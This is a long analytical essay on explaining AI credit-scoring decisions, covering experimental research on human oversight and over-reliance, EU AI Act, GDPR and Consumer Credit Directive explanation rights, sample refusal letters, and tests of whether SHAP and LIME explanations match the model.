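*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

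That comparison is mostly between studies with different tasks and participants, so it could miss a modest effect of explanations. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. Adding AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 where people were better alone, but adding people reduced the AI's performance by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, loan officers may be poor at judging when to overrule a scoring model, since banks buy these models largely because they expect them to predict default better than officers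 do.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3).

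The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. Feedback alone also isn't enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help.

A bank would struggle to provide such feedback because a loan can take years to go bad, and the bank can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Training officers on old files with known data errors is probably the nearest substitute, but it would teach them to find those errors rather than to judge credit risk.

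### Explanations in prose

Language models can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

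The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, although these participants also received feedback after each case. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Most of these participants were online workers with only a small payment at stake. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations. They made 3,002 decisions with no AI, with a bare AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions over the bare recommendation.

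*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes, for a business audience, a newer version of the study that is more critical of the written reasons. Evaluators who saw them were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including for ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that people were accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. A loan officer confirming refusals is in a similar position, and a wrong refusal harms the applicant.

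Professional knowledge offers some protection against accepting an AI's wrong answers, but not always when the AI explains its reasoning in writing. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a label, tutors accepted 66% of its wrong answers and online workers accepted 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

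Doctors are also susceptible to wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Those who were wrong at first adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. The citations had a large effect that these averages don't show.

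| | No cited source judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right answer | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Because the researchers did not assign support at random, the questions in the two columns may differ in other ways. The result is still striking because these were trained physicians who had looked at the evidence. A source can support a wrong answer, just as a SHAP chart can accurately describe a model that is wrong about an applicant.

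### When explanations have helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for written explanations. The study gave 80 people LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, chosen so that 60% of the answers were correct. Twenty participants received each kind of support.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Right overall |
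|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations improved both kinds of decision, which is what an explanation layer should do to serve the aims of Article 14. People who saw the explanations also did better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. With groups of only 20, the true effect could be quite different.

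Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern. In one experiment, 27 participants solved puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. In a second experiment with 100 people, those who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

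The contrast probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If the explanation misstates a premise, the reader can find the original in the question. A sentence about how shapes rotate is much harder to check against a grid of pictures. This cannot fully explain the contrast, because the expert explanations, which came from the study by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less. Those explanations were at most two sentences long and may have given readers too little to check.

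Whether explanations help also depends on how hard the decision is. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested 200 people on decisions of varying difficulty. Explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy, but this benefit disappeared as decisions got harder, and explanations may have increased over-reliance on the hardest ones.

Explanations that point at something visible have also worked for experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports experiments in which factory workers looked for defective products and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better with heatmaps that marked the suspicious area than with the AI's prediction alone. An inspector can check the marked spot for a scratch.

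A loan officer can't tell whether a SHAP value of −12.5 for savings should have been −8, but can check the input behind it. If the chart shows time in the current job as the main reason for a refusal, and the system has recorded zero months for someone whose payslips go back six years, the explanation has led the officer to a real error. An explanation layer built for this purpose would show each leading reason beside the value the model used and the document it came from. A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also gives some support for showing the source material. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more, although these were only correlations.

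None of these experiments tested loan officers with such a screen. The results make it plausible that a layer could help when the data is wrong, but they give much less reason to expect it to help when the model has learned the wrong weights from correct data.

### Overseeing a discriminatory system

In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of oversight, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system.

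The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025), a part of the Centre. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. Oversight can therefore fail without automation bias, the tendency to defer to the machine, because people who ignore good and bad advice alike do not correct the bad advice.

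The experiment compared fair with discriminatory advice, so it does not show whether explanations would have helped. A study described in the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* suggests that they might not. Participants read short biographies and decided whether to override an AI's prediction that someone was a teacher or a professor. The AI's explanations highlighted either relevant words, such as "research", or words related to gender, such as "she". Participants reacted to whether the highlighted words looked appropriate, and the explanations did not enable them to tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

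That reaction helps little when a credit model disadvantages a group through features that each look harmless. An officer who sees one file at a time also cannot know that the same file would have been approved under a different name, so finding discrimination is mainly a job for the bank's monitoring staff.

### Time, authority, training and outside information

Checking a file properly takes time, and the benefit shrinks as the model improves. An officer who spends five minutes on each of 50 files a day needs more than four hours. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, there is about one error a day to find. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 0.2%, the officer does the same work for one error every ten days, and will find it hard to stay alert.

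Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* treats this as an incentive problem. It warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay and accountability "can create the illusion of control without the reality", and recommends against asking people to check everything. A bank could instead send officers the files near the threshold, the unusual ones and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because the model can also be badly wrong about an applicant it scores with confidence.

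Article 26 requires the bank to give its overseers authority, which takes more than a working override button. An officer has to answer for overriding a refusal if the loan defaults, but will probably never hear again about a wrong refusal they confirmed. If the bank also ranks its officers by how rarely they disagree with the system, they will quickly learn not to disagree. Such rules make the Article 26 duty hard to meet, however good the explanations are.

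Training helps officers read a chart, but it does little to counter habit. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than lessons about bias did. The simplest such prompt is to ask officers for a preliminary view before they see the score. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate prices before seeing the model's prediction, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This step takes officers more time, though, and Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others.

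Officers also need information that the model lacks. Bansal and colleagues found that people gained more from AI on tasks where they and the AI tended to fail on different cases. An officer who sees only the model's inputs has little chance of correcting it, but one who can phone the applicant might learn that a drop in income was due to parental leave that ended last month. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, considers human judgement indispensable for such ambiguous lending cases. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the institute and partner universities, examines what influences the human part of consumer credit decisions.

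EU authorities know about these weaknesses. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making. It calls many common assumptions about how people monitor such systems overly optimistic and suggests practical measures for developers and deployers. The paper does not bind private banks, but a bank makes the same kind of assumption if it expects its officers to notice errors because a screen displays reasons.

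### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do the oversight expected of them. The second is that, by assuming that people can, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms and leave the overseer to take the blame for failures that began with the vendor or the agency.

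The experiments support the first part of this argument fairly well. Even the more successful designs left many errors uncorrected, and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Laboratory experiments can't test the second part, which is a claim about institutions. The temptation it describes is real, though, because adding an officer and an explanation screen costs a bank much less than replacing a scoring system it worries about.

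The AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. The vendor must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, and under the Commission's draft guidelines a bank cannot escape the high-risk category by having an officer make the final decision. But an overseer can still serve as legal cover in a less obvious way, because a vendor can list human oversight among the measures that reduce a known risk without showing that overseers catch the errors in question.

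Another reply is that removing the officer could be worse. The negative average that Vaccaro and colleagues report concerns accuracy, but a person can also correct a wrong record or listen to an objection. This is compatible with Green's argument, which does not propose removing people from decisions. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should show with evidence that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and the public should be able to review the agency's case.

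Green wrote about governments, and a private bank has no comparable public to consult, but it could still run the experiment. Before the scoring system goes live, some of the bank's officers could decide the same kinds of files with and without the explanation layer, including some files with known errors. The Act does not expressly require this test. If officers catch fewer errors with the layer, the bank could show them the explanation only after they record a preliminary decision, then test again.

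## Explaining a decision to the person affected

A refused applicant may know only that the bank said no, whereas the loan officer can open the file and question the data. EU law gives the applicant rights to an explanation under the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, for most consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive. A bank cannot satisfy any of these rights just by forwarding the output of an explanation layer.

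### Which decisions Article 86 covers

The European Parliament added Article 86 to the AI Act late in the negotiations. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense. Wendehorst had proposed wording for such rights in an earlier opinion for the ministry, so their reading is sympathetic, but it is also detailed and uses a credit check as its main example.

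The article covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the person's own view counts, a bank can't demand that a rejected applicant prove discrimination before it explains the refusal. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, most scholars think only negative effects count. An applicant who got the loan on the terms they asked for would then have no right to an explanation, but one who got it at a higher interest rate because of the system's score might.

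The words "on the basis of" are harder to interpret. Recital 171, which explains the article, refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. On that reading, a bank whose officers weigh the score against an interview and their own budget calculation might not have to explain its decision under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use of the output that can, by its nature, materially influence the result. They argue that the legislators deliberately made the article broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, and that it would otherwise add almost nothing. The article does not contain the word "mainly", which supports their reading, but a court could still use the recital to interpret it. The dispute matters little if the system recommends refusals and officers usually confirm them, because such decisions meet both tests.

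The bank, not the vendor, must give the explanation, and only if the applicant asks for it. The request can take any form, including a phone call. The bank doesn't need a special channel for these requests, but it breaches the article if applicants have no reliable way to reach it, or if its explanation is late or inadequate.

Applicants will often learn that they can ask for an explanation only when they receive the notice under Article 26(11). If the bank does not send it, an applicant may suspect that the bank used a scoring system but have no evidence. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should then have to give some account of how it decided, provided there are objective signs that it used AI, such as widespread use of these systems in the sector.

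### What the bank has to explain

Under Article 86, the bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" that cover both the system's role in how the bank reached its decision and the decision's main elements. The system's role plausibly includes what it recommended, when the officer saw the recommendation, and whether the officer could depart from it. The main elements are those of the bank's decision, not just of the score. If the bank refused the loan because of a rule against lending to people in a probationary period at work, even a perfect SHAP chart would not explain the refusal.

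How much detail the bank owes is debatable. On a broad reading, the purpose of the explanation determines its content. According to Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Sovrano and colleagues also link Article 86 to later steps such as contesting the decision. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, for example, a lender must assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about the applicant's finances, and must not use health data or information from social networks. An applicant can notice a breach only if the bank names the facts that affected the decision and the values it recorded for them.

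A narrower reading is possible because the article, unlike the GDPR, does not mention the "logic" of the system. A bank might therefore argue that it only has to describe the procedure and name a few main considerations. Sovrano and colleagues also point out that the explanations the law requires don't have to be fully personalised and may be addressed to an average customer.

The broad reading fits the recital better, but it doesn't entitle applicants to SHAP values or the model's inner workings. Even under the narrow reading, the bank must explain the system's role. The layer can't do this because it has no information about what the officer did with the score.

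### When Article 86 applies

Sources conflict on when Article 86 applies, partly because some treat the July amendment as a general postponement of the high-risk rules. The amended Article 113, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The postponement to December 2027 covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and no other exception mentions it.

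The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date still applies to provisions without their own date. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a page by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns that anyone who assumes a blanket extension risks overlooking duties that still apply. On the wording of Article 113, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

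A bank could still argue that Article 86 has had no practical effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The bank could also cite Article 111(2), which exempts older systems. Every scoring system in use today was on the market before that date, so the exemption arguably frees the bank from Article 86 for all of them until their design changes significantly.

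The wording of the exemption favours the bank, because it covers deployers as well as providers, and Article 86, like Article 26, is a rule about high-risk systems. An applicant could still argue that the European Parliament and Council justified the exemption on the ground that providers need time, and that a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the amendment, also gives August 2026 as the date and adds that breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act lists breaches of Article 26 among the offences that carry these fines, but not breaches of Article 86. Member States must still provide effective penalties for breaches of Article 86, according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, and an applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority.

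Compensation is harder to get. For financial loss, applicants would have to show that the missing explanation stopped them from challenging the refusal in time, and that the challenge would have succeeded.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

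In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union left less room for the argument, once accepted by many lawyers, that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person checks each case (*SCHUFA Holding*, C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its general scoring method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

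The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would have to explain a calculation it did not know.

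The bank in the running example uses the vendor's software itself, so there is no separate agency, but the reasoning still matters for its loan officers. If they confirm nearly every recommended refusal, the score in effect determines the outcome, and a click on "confirm" is unlikely to take the decision outside Article 22. The bank's record of overrides is therefore important evidence. A low override rate doesn't by itself prove that officers merely follow the score, since a good model should need few corrections. The bank should therefore also be able to show that officers had the training and authority to disagree and actually examined the files.

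### Why a formula is not an explanation

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, is about what the person affected must be told. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. She asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another court noticed that the information she had received suggested her creditworthiness was good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

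The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

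This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and vendors will probably quote it. But the Court did not approve any particular method, and it let the national court decide what was sufficient in the individual case. The word "actually" is at least as important for a bank that relies on an explanation layer. If the layer's reasons do not match what drove the score, the bank has not explained the procedure it applied, however readable the text is.

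Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. It also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

A bank therefore can't refuse to explain a decision just by pointing to a confidentiality clause in its contract with the vendor. It usually shouldn't need to, because telling one applicant that savings would have changed the result reveals very little about the model. Article 86 has no trade secret exception of its own, although its second paragraph allows for restrictions in other EU or national law.

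Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing in late 2025, conclude from both judgments that credit checks generally come under Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that companies could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act adopted in July. The consultancy usd reports in its overview, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, that the remaining parts of the package are still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

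### Which right the refused applicant can use

Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. This makes it a fallback, although Agent Liability EU calls it cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. If the score effectively decided the application, the GDPR already entitles the applicant to an explanation of the system's logic, and Article 86 can add only what the GDPR leaves out. Article 86 matters more if an officer really made the decision, because the GDPR right may not apply.

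For consumer loans, however, the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, provides much of the same protection. Member States had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, state their own view and request a review. Because the processing does not have to be fully automated, this is the simplest right for the applicant in the example to use. Article 86 matters more for credit outside the directive, such as mortgages and business loans to sole traders.

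| Right | When the applicant has it | What the bank must explain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is solely automated, or the score effectively decides | Logic, significance and likely consequences | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment for a consumer loan involves automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
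| AI Act, Article 86 | The decision is based on a high-risk system's output and no other EU law provides the right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the wording; effect before 2 December 2027 doubtful |

### Two letters to the same applicant

The applicant in the two-feature example has a stable income but no savings, and scores 50 when the bank requires 60. A bank that simply forwards the layer's output might send this letter:

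> We have refused your application. Your credit score was 50 (minimum: 60). Contributions to your score: income +12.5, savings −12.5.

Every number is correct, but the letter would probably fail under all three laws. The two contributions cancel out, so a reader can't see why they led to a refusal. The letter omits which group the layer compared the applicant with and whether a person was involved. A reader might also mistake 12.5 for the number of points that savings would add. The Court objected to formulas because people can't understand them, and that objection applies just as well to a list of SHAP values.

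The next letter would plausibly suffice. The loan amount and other details are invented.

| Text of the letter | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. | Bank |
| We use an AI system to estimate whether applicants will repay. It gave you a score of 50. It recommends refusal for scores below 60. | Scoring system for the score; bank for the threshold |
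| The main reason for your score was that you had no savings. Customers whose loans we approved had both savings and a stable income. | Layer, if it uses approved customers as the background |
| With savings of at least €2,000 and the same stable income, you would have scored 80, and the system would not have recommended refusal. | Layer for the new score; vendor for what counts as "savings" |
| Savings would not have been enough without a stable income. | Layer, if it tests this combination |
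| We may change the system before you apply again. | Bank |
| A loan officer saw the score, compared your form with your payslips and bank statements, and decided to follow the recommendation. The officer could have approved the loan. | Only the bank |
| We had no other reason for refusing. | Only the bank |
| Your form stated that you had no savings. If this is wrong, please send us a recent statement. | System log for the value; bank for its source |
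| You can tell us why you disagree and ask another member of staff to review the decision. | Bank |

The layer does the hardest calculations for this letter, but the sentences about the officer's review are the most difficult to write truthfully. If the officer confirmed the refusal after twenty seconds without opening the payslips, the bank can't say that the officer examined the file. It would have to say that the officer did not, and the applicant could use that as evidence that the decision was solely automated. The bank therefore has to record what officers do as they handle each file, because nobody will remember one file among thousands when the request arrives months later.

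A realistic model with several hundred features would make the letter harder to write. The bank would have to select a few reasons, and the vendor would have to supply descriptions of them that the bank could pass on to customers. A fixed template filled with checked values is safer than text from a language model, because some models often reversed the direction of a feature's effect in the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues.

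### Whether applicants understand

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. In Günther and colleagues' example, the refused 32-year-old learns that she needs another $10,000 in her account. She might plan to raise her yearly income from $50,000 to $55,000, save the extra $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. That plan assumes that a higher income can't hurt her chances and that being two years older makes no difference. She might also assume that people in similar circumstances would get the same advice.

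None of this follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues give an example of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, that would approve an applicant at the working hours given in the counterfactual but refuse them again if they worked more. They use the example to argue what people are likely to infer, but it doesn't measure what people actually infer. They also cite a 2024 user study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that people understand counterfactuals more easily when given a range of values that would work instead of a single value. The second letter uses such a range, "at least €2,000".

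Some explanations improve lay people's understanding, as the two-feature formula did in the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well people understood an algorithm for university admissions. People understood it better if they could see its inner workings or change an applicant's details and watch the result. The interactive version helped more but took longer. People's trust in the algorithm's decisions did not depend on how well they understood it, so a bank can't assume that customers who accept its letters have understood them.

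Participants in these two experiments were not dealing with refusals of their own, and a worried applicant may read less carefully. Before using its own letter, a bank could test it at little cost by giving it to a few dozen customers and asking them who made the decision, whether savings alone would have been enough, and what they would do if the bank's record of their savings were wrong. If many of them say that savings alone would have been enough, the bank should rewrite the letter, even if the layer's calculation is faithful.

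## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A letter that customers understand can still mislead them if its explanation does not match the model. Nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers and vendors test for properties that a faithful explanation should have. For example, changing the features that the explanation names should change the score. An unfaithful explanation can also have some of these properties.

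### The sum check

The simplest test of a SHAP explanation adds the values of all features to the average score in the background dataset. The result should be the applicant's score:

background average + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x)

For the refused applicant in the two-feature example, the check gives 50 + 12.5 − 12.5 = 50 with the whole population as the background, and 80 + 0 − 30 = 50 with approved customers as the background. Both explanations pass, so the check cannot help the bank choose between them. An invented explanation that gave income −40 and savings +40 would also pass with the population as the background, because 50 − 40 + 40 = 50.

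Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because a failure often means the layer explained a different version of the model or used a different scale from the displayed score. But some widely used software for estimating SHAP values forces them to add up, so even a poor estimate passes.

### How well a surrogate fits

LIME replaces the model near the applicant with a weighted sum *g*. The layer can measure how closely *g* reproduces the model's scores for the altered rows *z* that it sampled:

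R² = 1 − Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ π(z) [f(z) − m]²

Here π(z) is the weight LIME gives each row for its closeness to the applicant, and *m* is the weighted average score. A perfect fit gives 1.

Suppose LIME samples all four kinds of applicant in the example and weights them equally. The best-fitting sum is g = 25 + 30I + 20S. It gives savings a weight of 20, even though savings would raise this applicant's score by 30, and it still has a high R² of 0.93.

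If LIME uses only the applicant and the two kinds of people who differ in a single feature, it produces g = 30 + 20I + 30S, which fits them perfectly. The weight for savings is now right for this applicant. But the formula gives 60 points, just enough for a loan, to someone with savings but no stable income, whose real score is 40. A high R² therefore supports conclusions only about people like those in the sample.

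In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) raise the more basic objection that this kind of test shows how well an explanation reproduces the model's output, but not whether it reflects how the model reached that output. For example, a substitute model trained on the bank's log might reproduce the scores from applicants' postcodes even if the vendor's model uses only their incomes, as long as postcodes and incomes are correlated in the data.

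### Changing the features that the explanation names

Removal tests take away the features that an explanation ranks as important and measure how the model responds. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight faithfulness tests, including these two:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

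R is the set of features the explanation names, and *s* measures how strongly the model supports its decision. A high comprehensiveness score means the decision depends on the named features. A low sufficiency score means those features are enough to support it.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a model refuses anyone with at least one past default, and the explanation for an applicant with two defaults names only one. The explanation passes the sufficiency test because the model still refuses the applicant when the tester keeps only the named default. It fails the comprehensiveness test because, when the tester removes that default, the other one still leads to a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three common tests (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

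Infidelity measures whether an explanation correctly predicts how much the score will change. A version adapted to SHAP values replaces a set *J* of features and computes

[ Σ φⱼ − ( f(x) − f(x with J replaced) ) ]²

where the sum runs over the features in *J*. The tester averages the result over many sets, and a lower average is better. But the tester has to decide what to replace the features with, which is the same choice as choosing a background dataset. The table shows how the applicant's score changes with each choice, and what the two SHAP explanations imply. With population values, the change is an average over the population.

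| Replaced | Real change, population values | Real change, approved customers' values | Implied by income +12.5, savings −12.5 | Implied by income 0, savings −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | +15 | +30 | +12.5 | +30 |
| Income | −10 | 0 | −12.5 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |

The first explanation is nearly right if the tester uses population values, and the second is exactly right if the tester uses approved customers' values. Each is badly wrong with the other set of values. A vendor that tests SHAP values with the same background data it used to compute them is therefore partly comparing the method with itself. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the same objection to some existing tests, calling them too similar to the mechanics of the methods they evaluate.

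Removal tests, like the common version of SHAP, can also have the model score applicants who could not exist. No such applicants appeared in its training data, so its response to them may reveal little about how it treats real ones. Good results on these tests are also weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately absurd explanation method for images, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics.

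### Deciding what the explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests conflict because "faithful" does not specify what an explanation is meant to show about the model. A list of features could mean that the decision depends on them, or that they were enough to produce it. The tester has to choose between these readings based on the explanation's purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. The method uses a form of SHAP that compares the applicant with a single approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused an application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a more favourable profile.

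Interactions between features are harder to settle. In one of their examples, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a scale for probabilities), but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP divides the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the bank had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

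Ranking features by what each would change alone can miss features that matter. If a model imposes a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so this ranking gives neither problem any weight. For a letter meant to help applicants find errors, the bank could test the leading features in pairs as well as one at a time.

### Scrambling the model

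A faithful explanation should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a neural network's classification of an image. The researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the highlighted pixels before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network on them and compared its explanations with the original network's.

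Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM highlighted almost the same pixels whatever the weights were. Their results looked much like those of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative signs no longer matched the original after the network had lost much of what it had learned, but the highlighted pixels still looked plausible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the problem.

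Later work made failures harder to interpret. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that a method can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the model, and that Integrated Gradients passes if researchers account for the signs of its attributions. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the network's task.

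A credit model made of decision trees has no layers of weights, but the vendor can shuffle the repayment records among borrowers, train a second model on them and run the explanation layer on that model. SHAP and LIME should pass this test easily because they compute their results from the model's scores. The test is more useful when a language model writes the reasons directly from the application. If the language model still cites low income and a short time in the job when the second model produces the scores, it is describing what usually makes borrowers risky rather than how the model scored them.

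### Repeat runs and small changes

Stability tests take less effort. The first recalculates the explanation with the same applicant, model and background data. LIME and many SHAP tools draw random samples, so the leading reason may differ between runs. A vendor can make the output identical every time by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. But this only hides the variation, so a tester should try different seeds.

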